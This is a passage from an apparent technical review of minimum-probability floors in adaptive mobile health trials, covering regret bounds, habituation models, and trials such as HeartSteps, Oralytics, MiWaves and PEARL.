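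The wrapper called *data dropping* hides some outcomes from the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm wants to send a suggestion with probability 0.95, but the ceiling is 0.8:

1. The app draws a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is 0.8 or less, the app sends the suggestion. The algorithm would have sent it too, so it gets the outcome to learn from.
3. If the number is above 0.95, the app sends nothing. The algorithm would have done the same, and again it gets the outcome.
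4. If the number falls between 0.8 and 0.95, the algorithm would have sent a suggestion, but the app stays silent. The researchers keep this outcome for their analysis, and the algorithm never receives it.

Here the algorithm loses 15% of its data, but it learns only from choices it would have made itself. Theorem 4 states that the regret against the true best option is then at most

*R*(*p*<sub>max</sub>*T*) + (1 − *p*<sub>max</sub>)*T*,

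where *p*<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling, and the scale of the reward is such that one wrong choice costs at most 1. The first term is the algorithm's ordinary regret on the decisions it effectively controls. The second is the most that the forced decisions can cost. For an algorithm whose regret bound is √*T*, with a floor of 0.1 and 10,000 decisions, the first term is about 95 and the second is 1,000. Against the clipped oracle, only the first term counts.

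The theorem requires either that earlier choices don't affect which situations come up later, or that the algorithm's original guarantee holds for any sequence of situations. Prompts that gradually wear people out violate the first condition, so in a health app the guarantee usually depends on the second.

In *action flipping*, the algorithm makes a choice, the app reverses it with a probability equal to the floor, and the algorithm updates as if the app had carried out the original choice. Only the researchers' records show which action the app took. With a floor of 0.2, a fifth of the outcomes that the algorithm attributes to each option, sending a suggestion or staying silent, followed the other one. The difference between the options therefore looks 60% as large as it is, and the algorithm needs about 2.8 times as much data to detect it. Flipping also changes probabilities that were already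 within the permitted range. If the algorithm would send with probability 0.8, clipping leaves that probability unchanged, but flipping lowers it to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68.

In exchange, flipping works with a wide range of algorithms, including some that plan over a series of decisions. Flipping makes the app a noisier environment for the algorithm. If the algorithm's guarantee covers such environments, Theorem 5 shows that the same guarantee holds against the clipped oracle.

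### A simulated walking trial

Yao and colleagues tested these methods in a simulator modeled on HeartSteps. Each simulated trial had 20 users and lasted 90 days, with one decision a day about whether to send a message. The outcome was the square root of the day's step count, and the effect of a message changed over the 90 days. They ran 1,000 trials per algorithm. To reach their target power of 0.8, their formula gave a floor of 0.243.

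Yao and colleagues compared three algorithms. ACTS is a form of Thompson sampling that models only the effect of the message. BOSE flips a fair coin until the estimated effect is clearly larger than its uncertainty, then picks the option that looks better. LinUCB always picks the option with the higher optimistic estimate. The table gives each user's total loss over 90 days, in square-root steps. The clipped algorithms' losses against the true oracle are calculated from the average rewards they report.

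| Method | Power | Loss against the true oracle | Loss against the clipped oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 throughout | 0.91 | 223 | 117 |
| ACTS, unclipped | 0.39 | 41 | – |
| ACTS, clipped | 0.79 | 108 | 3 |
| BOSE, unclipped | 0.67 | 204 | – |
| BOSE, clipped | 0.90 | 218 | 112 |
| LinUCB, clipped | 0.80 | 111 | 5 |

All three clipped algorithms in the table reached the target power, within the simulation's margin of error, and neither unclipped one did. (Unclipped linUCB doesn't randomize, so the test can't be used on its data.) Clipped ACTS came within 3 units of the clipped oracle but fell 108 units short of the true oracle, so almost all of its loss came from the floor rather than from slow learning.

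The basic formula predicts this loss well. Randomizing 50:50 loses half the gap each day, so its total loss of 223 means that the daily gaps added up to about 446. Multiplying 446 by the floor of 0.243 gives a predicted loss of 108, and the clipped oracle lost about 106.

Clipping ACTS reduced each user's daily steps by roughly 140 out of about 8,400, or 1.6%. For BOSE, Yao and colleagues report a reduction of around 100 steps a day, but their average rewards imply something nearer 30, which is about the size of the simulation error. Clipping made little difference to BOSE because even the unclipped version hardly personalized anything and did only slightly better than a coin flip. A small difference between the clipped and unclipped versions of an algorithm can therefore mean either that the floor is harmless or that the algorithm had little benefit to lose.

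The two wrappers and simple clipping gave similar results for most algorithms in this simulator. The largest differences appeared in a separate benchmark with artificial data, where unclipped ACTS improved on coin flipping by 0.73 units of reward. ACTS kept 0.56 of this improvement with data dropping and 0.53 with clipping, but only 0.27 with action flipping.

Yao and colleagues also tested what happens when the designers' assumptions are wrong. When the designers overestimated an effect by 10%, the calculated floor fell to 0.187, and the power of clipped ACTS and clipped linUCB fell to about 0.72. When the simulated users' behavior was more variable at weekends, all three algorithms still reached the target power, but with a calculated floor of 0.433, which gives up most of the personalization and leaves only 13% of the possible improvement over a coin flip.

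The most damaging mistake was leaving an important feature out of the model of the effect, which reduced power to 0.71 for clipped BOSE, 0.52 for clipped ACTS and 0.40 for clipped linUCB. Power stayed at 0.93 under 50:50 randomization. When researchers misunderstand how the effect varies, as they probably do in a new field, a calculated floor therefore protects a trial much less than 50:50 randomization does.

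### When people get tired of prompts

The formula for the basic cost treats the gap between the options as fixed, but each prompt can weaken the next. Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, studied floors in a model where this happens. Each option has a hidden state *x* for each person, which changes from one decision to the next:

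*x<sub>t+1</sub>* = *a x<sub>t</sub>* + *b u<sub>t</sub>* + *k*,

where *u<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the app used the option and 0 if it didn't. The expected reward from using the option is a fixed effect θ, shared by everyone, plus a multiple of *x*. If *b* is negative, each use makes the option less effective (habituation), and the effect returns while the app leaves the option alone (recovery). The number *a* sets the speed. With *a* = 0.8, a third of the fatigue from one prompt remains after five decisions, and with *a* = 0.5 only 3% does.

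Their algorithm, ROGUE-TS, is Thompson sampling for this model. For each option, it keeps a probability distribution over the fixed effect and the person's current state. At each decision, it draws a value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest predicted reward. It then uses the outcome to update the distribution for that option, and the equation above to move the states of all the options forward. Li and colleagues prove that its regret grows no faster than about *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, a bound that grows more slowly than *T* but much faster than √*T*.

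Like Yao and colleagues, they calculate the floor from the power that the trial needs. With the effect measured on the same scale as the reward, the formula is

*p*<sub>min</sub> = (1/*T*) × [ (1 + |*a*|) / |1 − |*a*|| + 2σ²*z*² / (*N*Δ²) ],

where *T* is the number of decisions per person, *N* the number of people, σ² the noise variance, Δ the smallest effect worth detecting, and *z* a constant set by the error rates. The bracket is the number of times that each person must receive each option. Its second term is the familiar requirement for enough data, shared out among the participants. The first term is an allowance for not knowing how tired of the option each person was at the start.

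That allowance is 3 uses per person for *a* = 0.5, 9 for *a* = 0.8 and 19 for *a* = 0.9, and it doesn't shrink as the trial recruits more people. In a trial with 90 decisions per person and *a* = 0.9, the calculated floor can't fall below 19/90 = 0.21, even with a million participants. Li and colleagues write that clipping becomes negligible as the number of participants grows, but by their formula the trial must also get longer, so that the constant number of forced choices becomes a smaller share of the total.

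Each user gets a separate floor, based on the option that needs the most exploration. People whose fatigue fades slowly have an *a* close to 1, so they get the highest floors. This makes sense for estimation, but it means that the people who take longest to recover from prompts get the most prompts they don't need.

Li and colleagues tested clipping in two settings. The first was an invented trial with 15 people, 90 decisions each and three options, repeated 1,000 times. The target for each comparison was to detect the better option 90% of the time. The clipped algorithms exceeded this target, while the unclipped versions missed it but had lower regret. Choosing uniformly at random gave the highest power and the highest regret. The clipped algorithms exceeded the target even though the true effect was half the size used to calculate the floor, so the floor was higher than the test required.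 Li and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is conservative and suggest a lower floor where interventions are risky.

The second setting used data from a micro-randomized trial with office workers. Every half hour, an app prompted them to stand up, prompted them to move or sent nothing, and the outcome was the reduction in sitting time over the next half hour. Li and colleagues fitted their model to these data and simulated new trials with 210 decisions per person. The estimated effects were 1.15 for the standing prompt, 0.84 for the moving prompt and 0.39 for no message. Again, only the clipped algorithms had both enough power and less regret than uniform randomization.

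They also ran simulations based on mood records from 43 people with bipolar disorder, who had logged their symptoms twice a day for six weeks. In these simulations, algorithms that modeled habituation did better than ordinary Thompson sampling. But all the algorithms were unclipped, so the results provide no evidence about how much a floor would reduce performance in a mental health app.

Habituation also changes the loss from a floor on silence. In an invented example, suppose a prompt is worth 1 − 0.7*q*, where *q* is the share of recent decisions with a prompt, and silence is worth nothing. An app that always prompts averages 0.3 per decision. An algorithm that compares only immediate outcomes would keep prompting, since a prompt still beats silence by 0.3. A floor of 0.2 on silence reduces *q* to 0.8 and raises the average to 0.8 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.35. The person is better off because the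 forced rests keep the prompts effective. With weaker habituation (0.5 instead of 0.7), the same floor lowers the average by 0.02 per decision, a fifth of the loss the basic formula predicts. A floor on prompts has no such benefit, since it adds interruptions for people who may already be tired of them.

### What simulated users leave out

Checking power almost always requires simulation, because the same trial has to be run hundreds of times. Simulations also show the true regret, which nobody can observe in a real trial. But simulated users do only what the programmers thought of, and in these studies they never delete the app because of one badly timed message, mute it during a stressful week or tell a friend to avoid it. If forced prompts drive real people away, those people lose every later benefit they would have had, and none of the figures above include that loss.

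The simulations also give the algorithms an advantage. Li and colleagues' simulated users follow the same type of equation that ROGUE-TS uses to predict them. Yao and colleagues tuned each algorithm on 1,000 simulated people, which they note no real team could do. Their test with the missing feature shows how much the results can change when the model is wrong in just one respect.

The gap between the options is also an input to a simulation, even when researchers estimate it from real data. The loss from a floor is proportional to that gap. A simulation can show that a floor of 0.2 reduces walking by 140 steps a day if messages work as well as the programmers assumed, but it can't test that assumption. An average over simulated users is also little help in judging the risk to a rare person for whom the worse option is dangerous.

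### Why low regret and precise estimates conflict

Better algorithms can reduce the regret that comes from slow learning, but not the part that pays for information. Suppose a trial uses the worse option *m* times in total, and each use costs the gap Δ. The regret is then *m*Δ. With *m* outcomes, the variance of the estimated effect can't be lower than σ²/*m*, even if researchers know the better option's average exactly. Multiplying the two gives

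regret × variance of the estimate ≥ σ²Δ.

Halving the standard error therefore takes four times the regret. This simple version assumes a constant effect and an estimate based on direct comparison.

It also gives the minimum regret for a single test. To detect an effect Δ with 80% power, a trial needs to estimate the effect with a variance of about Δ²/7.85, so the total regret across all participants must be at least 7.85σ²/Δ. This minimum doesn't depend on the size of the trial, so recruiting more people only spreads it over more participants. The table applies this to the earlier example with 140 decisions per person and an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, assuming the algorithm stays at its floor throughout.

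| People in the trial | Calculated floor | Total loss (standard deviations) | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.34 | 119 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 90 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 83 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 81 | 0.4 |

In the trial with 100 people, each participant gives up a total of 0.8 standard deviations of one outcome over ten weeks. If the outcome were steps in a half-hour window, that would be less than the difference between an ordinary half hour and a fairly active one. This is a small loss to accept for finding out whether an app works. The loss is larger if the team sets the floor well above the calculated value to allow for later analyses, and it keeps growing if the floor stays in place after the team knows whether the app works.

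Simchi-Levi and Wang have studied the general conflict between low regret and precise estimates. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (2024) credits them with the leading result, which concerns *Pareto-optimal* designs. A design is Pareto-optimal if reducing either its regret or its estimation error would increase the other. The theory describes the available combinations, and people still have to choose among them. *Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design* (2024) reports that a 2017 paper had already combined regret and estimation error in a single loss function. A team that uses such a function has to state how much lost benefit it would accept for a given gain in precision.

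There may be an exception when people's circumstances are diverse enough. *Online Experimental Design* also cites an argument by Duan and colleagues that regret and estimation error can then both be as low as possible. The intuition is that if prompts are best for some people and silence is best for others, an algorithm that always does what's best will still collect plenty of data on both. But positivity fails for the people who never get a prompt, so estimating the effect on them would require a model.

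Adapting the probabilities conflicts with precision only when the algorithm does it to give participants better outcomes. An algorithm can also adapt to improve precision. If outcomes vary more after one option, the most precise design uses that option more often, and the algorithm can learn the right proportions as it goes. *Optimal Adaptive Experimental Design for Estimating Treatment Effect* (Simchi-Levi, 2024) found that such a design comes close to the best possible accuracy with as few as two or three updates.

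### Alternatives to a constant floor

An alternative is to mix random and adaptive assignment, as in *Algorithms for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (2021). In the simplest version, with two options, the app flips a fair coin for a fixed share ε of decisions and follows the algorithm for the rest. If the algorithm would send with probability *p*, the app sends with probability ε/2 + (1 − ε)*p*, so flipping a coin for 20% of decisions creates a floor of 0.1. Action flipping produces the same probabilities, but here the algorithm learns from what the app actually did.

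A mixture lets probabilities change smoothly, as some statistical methods require. Analysts can also study the coin flips alone as a small trial with constant probabilities inside the larger one. But a mixture weakens every preference, including moderate ones. With a floor of 0.1, it reduces a probability of 0.8 to 0.74, while clipping would leave it unchanged. A team could limit the resulting loss by flipping coins more often where the options look nearly equal, since a wrong choice there does little harm.

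Kasy and Sautmann's *Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice* (2021) proposes *exploration sampling* for trials that aim to pick one option for later use. The method assigns people to each option in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the option's Thompson sampling probability. Suppose four messages have Thompson probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Exploration sampling changes these to about 0.49, 0.30, 0.16 and 0.05. The leading message's share never exceeds half, and most of the rest goes to its closest rivals.

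This helps a team choose among many messages, but it can't replace a floor in an app that decides only whether to send one. With two options, *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both, so the method always assigns each with probability 1/2 and never personalizes. The probability of a clearly inferior option can still shrink toward zero when there are more than two.

A floor that shrinks over time adds less regret in the long run. Over a year with five decisions a day, a constant floor of 0.1 forces about 180 choices of the option that looks worse, while the 1/√*t* schedule forces about 85. Yao and colleagues mention floors that adapt during a trial as a topic for future work. Li and colleagues suggest lowering the floor once the estimates are precise enough.

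All of this assumes that the better option stays better. Suppose instead that the neglected option becomes the better one every 1,000 decisions, or about every 200 days. The favored option's outcomes don't change, so the algorithm can detect the switch only by trying the neglected option, which it must do ten times. At a floor of 0.1, that takes about 100 decisions. The table gives the total loss per 1,000 decisions, as a multiple of the gap.

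| Floor | Decisions until the algorithm notices | Loss before it notices | Loss afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 190 | 40 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| 0.3 | 33 | 23 | 290 | 313 |

In this example, a floor of 0.1 benefits the participants themselves, regardless of what researchers learn. Reducing it to 0.02 would nearly triple their losses. The best floor is roughly the square root of the ratio of tries needed to decisions between switches, so it falls to about 0.03 if switches come only every 10,000 decisions. A floor that keeps shrinking eventually becomes too low if people keep changing at any regular rate. A team that runs an app for years therefore has a reason to keep some floor even after the trial ends, but the right level depends on how often people change, which the team can learn only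 by continuing to explore.

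## Trials that ran with floors: HeartSteps, Oralytics and MiWaves

HeartSteps V2 tested a learning algorithm with a probability floor in people whose blood pressure was in the stage 1 hypertension range. Five times a day for 90 days, the app decided whether to send each participant a walking suggestion. Liao and colleagues planned to keep the probability of sending one between 0.1 and 0.8 so that the data would stay useful for later analyses and the algorithm wouldn't lock into one policy.

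The HeartSteps team had already seen the value of randomized data, because they built the new algorithm from the records of HeartSteps V1. They used those records to set the algorithm's prior distribution, estimate how noisy step counts are, and build a simulator for tuning it. In the V1 data, the steps someone took in the half hour before a decision point strongly predicted the steps they took afterwards, but didn't predict whether a suggestion would help. The algorithm therefore uses recent steps to predict ordinary activity, but not to estimate the effect of a suggestion. If V1 had sent suggestions only to people who had been sitting still, the team couldn't have made that distinction.

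### How HeartSteps V2 set its probabilities

Every night, the HeartSteps V2 algorithm updated a separate estimate for each person of how much a suggestion increased their walking over the next half hour. The estimate depended on where the person was, how much they had been using the app, how variable their step count had been at that time of day, and their recent "dosage", a running count of messages that shrinks by 5% at each decision point. A message therefore counts for half as much after about 13 decision points, or a little under three days.

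Ordinary Thompson sampling would send a suggestion with the probability that its effect is above zero. HeartSteps V2 used a threshold that could be higher than zero. This threshold was the drop in later steps (on a logarithmic scale) that the algorithm predicted one more suggestion would cause through fatigue. The trial protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, says that when people stop responding, the probabilities fall "to give the individual a break". The floor keeps the probability above zero, so people could still receive suggestions during that break.

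Over 90 days, a participant who was always available would reach 450 decision points. With the planned limits of 0.1 and 0.8 on the probability of sending a suggestion, the algorithm would on average send at least 45 suggestions even if sending were never the better choice, and withhold at least 90 even if sending were always better.

### What the pilot changed

Liao and colleagues found that seven of the first eight people to use the algorithm walked more in the half hours after decision points than they had in their first week, when the app sent no suggestions. The average increase was 125 steps per half hour, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of it came from the suggestions.

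The eighth person walked less, and the estimated effect of a suggestion on this participant started out positive and fell below zero. The probability of sending still stayed between 0.2 and 0.4, which Liao and colleagues thought was probably too high for a three-month program that also sent other kinds of messages. It stayed there because one person's step counts are so noisy that the estimate remained uncertain, and Thompson sampling keeps trying an option while its effect is uncertain. The floor of 0.1 wasn't the cause, since the probability never got that low.

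Another participant responded strongly at first, then began to lose interest around July 10. The probability of sending a suggestion didn't really start to fall until July 16, about 30 decision points later. Liao and colleagues concluded that the app should react faster to fatigue and send fewer suggestions when there is little evidence that they help.

The rule that the team intended for the trial itself does send less when the evidence is weak. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, give it as a formula. If *p* is the algorithm's probability that a suggestion is worth sending, the app sends one with probability

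min(0.8, 0.2 + 1.6 × max(*p* − 0.5, 0)).

| Algorithm's probability that sending is worthwhile | Sending probability, pilot rule | Sending probability, trial rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The new rule doubles the floor on suggestions to 0.2, but the app also drops to that floor as soon as sending looks no better than not sending. When the data don't show whether a suggestion would help, the app now sends nothing four times out of five. The unresponsive pilot participant would have had a constant probability of 0.2 instead of one that rose as high as 0.4. People for whom suggestions clearly don't work are worse off, because they get twice as many as they would have under the pilot rule.

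For the first week, the app sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 0.25 while the algorithm collected data. Counting that week, a participant who was always available would miss at least 109 of 450 suggestions on average if sending were always best, and would receive at least 92 if sending were never best. That minimum of 92 is about double the 45 in the original plan.

### Testing whether the personalization was real

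After the trial, Ghosh and colleagues asked whether the algorithm had learned anything about individuals. Its forecasts for some of the 91 users looked convincing, but the patterns could have arisen by chance. For one person, it predicted on almost every day that a suggestion would help. For another, it predicted that suggestions would help at times of day when the person's activity had been steady, but not when it had been erratic. When an algorithm randomizes and then learns from the results, a few lucky outcomes early on can shift its forecasts for weeks.

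Their test reruns the trial in a world where there is nothing to learn:

1. Fit a model of each user's step counts to the real data.
2. Set the effect of a suggestion to zero in that model, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the algorithm on the simulated user from the first day, with new random draws for every decision.
4. Repeat this 500 times, and count how often the forecasts look as striking as the real ones.

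They called a user "interesting" if the forecast was positive on at least 90% of days, or on at most 10%. Of the 63 users with enough usable days, 18 were interesting. That count by itself isn't unusual, since about a fifth of the simulated trials produced at least 18.

The direction of the forecasts is much more informative. In the real trial, 17 of the 18 users had forecasts that were nearly always positive, and no simulated trial came close to that number. Simulated trials instead produced more users with nearly always negative forecasts, probably because the algorithm subtracts a penalty for fatigue, which pushes a forecast below zero when the true effect is zero. So the algorithm had found real evidence that suggestions helped many people. For 13 of the 18 users, the simulations almost never produced forecasts as extreme as theirs, but the other five users' forecasts may have been due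 to chance.

The same method can test each feature the algorithm used to tell situations apart. The forecasts depended consistently on the variability of recent activity for 39 of 60 users, and on location for 7 of 12. Both counts were higher than in any of the 500 simulated trials. The forecasts depended consistently on app engagement for only 4 of 43 users, fewer than chance produced. The HeartSteps team had expected engagement to matter, so Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the team may want to redefine that feature before the next trial.

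This kind of test needs an algorithm that randomizes. With fixed outcomes, a deterministic algorithm would make the same choices in every rerun, leaving no spread of results to compare with the real one. The test also has limits that affect how much can be concluded from the 17 users. The simulated users follow the same type of linear model that the algorithm assumes, and the test accounts only for chance in the algorithm's own draws, not in who joined the trial. It can show that a forecast was more than noise, but not how many extra steps anyone took because of it.

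### A much lower floor for more frequent decisions

HeartSteps V2 and its longer successor, V3, had a separate component that told people to stand up or stretch after they had been sitting for a while. Meng, Dempsey and colleagues (2025) studied how well this component kept to its schedule in *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*. The app decided every five minutes whether to send a message, so a floor of 0.1 would have sent people far too many messages. The probability of sending one had to stay between 0.005 and 0.2.

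The algorithm was designed to send an average of 1.5 messages a day, spread evenly over the times when a person was sitting and available. It didn't learn which messages worked. If a four-hour block were certain to contain 20 such times, the algorithm could send a message at each with probability 0.5/20 = 0.025, which would meet the block's budget of half a message on average. Because the number of such times couldn't be known in advance, the algorithm set the probability by dividing what was left of the budget by a prediction of how many remained.

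The 82 participants averaged 1.49 messages a day (95% interval about 1.37 to 1.62). Individual averages varied widely, because the app used the same prediction formula for everyone and never updated it. Meng and colleagues consider the result a success for the group but not for each person.

The app sent messages at 10,137 of 166,742 eligible moments, about 6%. If every moment provided independent information, that would be worth as much as 38,000 decisions at 50:50. Moments five minutes apart are far from independent, so the true figure is lower, but the large number of moments explains how researchers can learn from such small probabilities. In a trial with 140 decisions per person, a floor of 0.005 would be too low to be useful, because it guarantees an average of less than one message per person.

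### Oralytics: learning from everyone's toothbrush

Oralytics, designed for people at risk of dental disease, combined a toothbrush that recorded brushing with an app that could send a prompt before the usual morning and evening brushing times. Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles used it for 70 days each, which gave 140 decision points per person. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the algorithm worked and what went wrong.

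A single model served all the participants. The algorithm updated it every Sunday with everyone's data, so a prompt that did nothing for one person still informed decisions about the others. About five people joined every two weeks, and the later ones benefited from exploration on the earlier ones. In HeartSteps V2, by contrast, exploration on one person informed decisions only about that person.

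Trella and colleagues reran the trial in a simulator fitted to the real data. Pooling everyone's data gave an average of 69.7 seconds of good brushing per session, compared with 69.4 seconds when the algorithm learned separately for each participant. They conclude that pooling was worthwhile. The gain is small, but it suggests that pooling did no harm on average, even though the participants differed from each other.

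Oralytics kept its probabilities within a range by using a smooth logistic curve instead of ordinary clipping, to make results easier to replicate. The curve's lower and upper limits, which were 0.1 and 0.9 in the team's earlier simulations, act as the floor and ceiling. The probability approaches these limits without quite reaching them. With those limits, over 140 decision points, someone who would do better without prompts would still get somewhat more than 14 on average, and someone who always benefits from prompts would miss somewhat more than 14.

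Trella and colleagues used the resampling test to find out what the algorithm had learned in 16 kinds of situation. They highlight three:

| Situation | What the algorithm appeared to learn | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor brushing, few recent prompts, app not opened the day before | Prompts help | Real |
| Morning, nearly ideal brushing, several recent prompts, app opened the day before | Prompts don't help | Real |
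| Morning, poor brushing, several recent prompts, app not opened the day before | Prompts help | Probably chance |

"Poor" brushing means about 28 seconds per session over the past week, and "nearly ideal" about 100 seconds. The first two results make sense, because someone who already brushes well has little to gain from another reminder. The third is more useful as a warning that apparent learning may not be real. Its graph climbed steadily through the trial, but the algorithm produced very similar graphs when prompts had no effect in that situation.

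Among 16 situations, one or two results may seem real by chance, even after such a test. The simulator also assumed that a prompt could never make someone brush less, because Trella and colleagues considered such an effect "nonsensical" in this setting. They may be right about brushing, but a simulator with that assumption can't show whether forced prompts annoy people into ignoring the app, which is the main harm a floor on prompts might do.

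Trella and colleagues showed that an algorithm with built-in randomness can run for ten months and learn something real. They left the trial's main health results to a separate analysis, so their paper doesn't establish whether the prompts improved participants' dental health. They planned a second phase, a randomized controlled trial, for spring 2025.

### When the software fails

All the statistical methods that use a floor assume that researchers know the probability behind each decision, but software problems can change that probability or corrupt the record of it. Oralytics had an automated system that monitored the algorithm's *fidelity*, meaning whether it was running as designed, and responded when it wasn't. The team planned the responses in advance because improvised repairs would have changed the registered intervention.

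The most useful precaution was to schedule decisions far ahead. Each morning, the service drew random decisions for the rest of a participant's 70 days and sent the list to their phone. The service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and for two more in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones kept using the last list they had received. Those decisions relied on older information, but they were still random, with known probabilities.

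If the service couldn't build a new list, it sent a prompt with probability 0.5 at each decision. This affected one participant on each of two occasions and five on another. If each failure lasted a day, the fallback determined about 14 of the trial's roughly 11,000 decisions about whether to send a prompt. A probability of 0.5 is a sensible fallback for research because it needs no information about the person and gives the most precise estimates. However, the participant may suddenly get prompts that the algorithm had learned to avoid, which hardly matters for a message about brushing but would matter for an option that can do harm.

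In the third type of failure, some of a participant's data were missing or malformed, and the service stored that record without learning from it. These precautions did not prevent a storage error that made 7 participants' data unusable. Excluding 7 of the 79 participants loses about as much information as moving a trial from 50:50 to 65:35 randomization, so careful data storage can matter as much as a moderate change in the floor.

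In HeartSteps, a time-zone error made the component for long periods of sitting miscalculate the hour, and the probability of sending a message fell to the minimum of 0.005 at the affected moments. With roughly 26 eligible moments a day, someone stuck at that floor would get about one message a week instead of the intended ten. The floor kept some messages going out, but each one would count 200 times in a reweighted analysis. Meng and colleagues excluded the 5% of blocks that had many such errors.

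A server fault also wiped out nearly two months of step counts in early 2020. In the walking component, some sensor data arrived too late for the nightly update, so the algorithm used filled-in values, which the database later replaced with the real ones. Anyone who recalculates the probabilities from that database will get some of them wrong. If an analyst believes the app sent a message with probability 0.2 when the true figure was 0.005, the outcome will get a weight of 5 instead of 200, and no floor can correct that. Saving the probability itself at each decision, along with the information the algorithm had at the time, prevents this error.

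### MiWaves and the price of having many options

The trial of MiWaves, the app for reducing cannabis use, ran for 30 days with 122 young adults. The probability of sending a message stayed between 0.2 and 0.8. Trella and colleagues list it among the trials in which an algorithm learned while people were using the app.

A range that wide is more than enough to test whether messages work at all. If a message changes the outcome by a tenth of a standard deviation and the algorithm stays at its floor for the whole trial, the power formula for clipped algorithms implies that a trial with 122 people would need about 40 available decision points per person, or little more than one a day, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

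Comparing the six kinds of message is much harder. If the app divided its messages evenly, the probability of each kind could fall to 0.2/6, or about 0.03. To test one kind against sending nothing, the trial would then need about 200 decision points per person, or nearly seven a day. A floor on "any message" preserves evidence about prompting but leaves little evidence about wording. That may be the right priority in a pilot, when the team doesn't yet know whether people will tolerate the messages.

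### Trials that explored in other ways

Some trials of learning health apps have had no fixed floor. In *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, an app called CalFit recalculated each person's step goal every week from their own history, while the control group always had a goal of 10,000 steps. The algorithm was deterministic, so two people with the same history got the same goal. Because people were randomized to the two versions of the app, researchers could still compare the versions fairly, but they couldn't tell what would have happened if the app had given someone a goal of 7,000 steps on a day when it chose 8,000. A team that only wants to know whether its whole intervention works better than the alternative doesn't need a floor.

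The REINFORCE trial, which personalized messages about taking medicine, and Piette and colleagues' trial of chronic pain care also assigned each person to either a learning program or an alternative. Their main comparisons were between people in the two groups, so they didn't depend on the program giving every option a minimum probability.

A weight-loss study that Liao and colleagues describe separated exploration from exploitation completely. Twice a week for 12 weeks, it chose among three types of support. It chose at random for 10 of the 24 decisions and picked the apparent winner for the other 14, so each person tried each type only about three times at random, which is very little data. During the exploitation decisions, the losing types had zero probability of being chosen, so the study could not have detected whether someone's needs had changed by then.

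An earlier study, *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes*, chose activity messages using softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann sampling. This method sets no minimum probability, so a message that seems bad becomes rare but never impossible. People's activity rose by 0.012 a day on the study's scale under the learned policy and fell by 0.004 a day in the control group, a difference well outside the margin of error. Under the initial policy, before the algorithm had learned much, the trend was −0.001 a day, but with a standard error of 0.008. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that learned messages work better than the control condition than that they work better than the initial policy.

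### The largest comparison of learning with pure chance

Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to measuring how much less effective randomizing makes an intervention. They enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users in a trial called PEARL and assigned them to four groups for 60 days. One group got no extra messages. The other three got one a day, on one of six themes, in the morning or the afternoon, which made 12 options. The app chose the theme and time at random for one of these groups and used a learning algorithm for another. It followed fixed rules for the third, based on a survey about what kept each person from exercising.

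| Comparison | Extra daily steps, month 1 | Extra daily steps, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning vs. no messages | 296 | 210 |
| Learning vs. random choice | 218 | 147 |
| Random choice vs. no messages | 78 | 63 |
| Fixed rules vs. no messages | 58 | 75 |

Random messages and survey-based messages had no detectable effect compared with no messages. Messages chosen by the learning algorithm clearly outperformed random ones in the first month. In the second month, the trial's main test, the advantage was 147 steps, with a 95% interval from about −15 to 309, so the true advantage may have been much smaller or absent. The analysis covers only the 7,711 people who met the entry criteria and had enough step data, and 86% of them were women. The learning algorithm pooled data across people, which can make ordinary margins of error too narrow.

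The learning algorithm also explored, by picking one of the 12 options at random for a fixed share of decisions. Lee and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of that share. They define ε as the share of random choices and set it at 0.7 or 0.8, but they also write that a lower ε means more exploration, which would be true only if ε were the share of decisions that followed the algorithm's advice. The floor for each option was about 0.06 on the first reading and about 0.02 on the second.

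The two readings give very different estimates of how many steps were lost to exploration. If the algorithm chose at random a quarter of the time, the 147 extra steps are three quarters of what it would have achieved without those random choices. The full gain would then be 196 steps a day, and exploration reduced it by 49. If the algorithm chose at random three quarters of the time, the full gain would be 588 steps, and exploration reduced it by 441. The lower estimate is easier to believe, since even in its best month the learning group was only about 300 steps ahead of people who got no messages. Both estimates assume that the algorithm would have learned just as well without exploring, which might not be true.

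PEARL also provides some evidence about whether badly chosen messages drive people away. The group that got no messages had the highest rate of formal withdrawal, 13.5%, compared with about 10.6% for the other three groups combined. In the exit survey, 74% of people who got random messages said they would recommend them to friends or family, compared with 78% of those whose messages were chosen by the learning algorithm. More people in the learning group thought the messages were relevant and well tailored to them (37% against 27%). So people noticed the difference in quality, but few seem to have resented the random messages.

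Those answers come from the minority who completed the survey, which probably left out people who had stopped paying attention. The messages were also easy to dismiss and came only once a day. No group had an algorithm that could choose to send nothing, so we can't learn from PEARL how people feel about the prompts that a floor adds on days when the app has good reason to leave them alone.

### Nobody has randomized the floor

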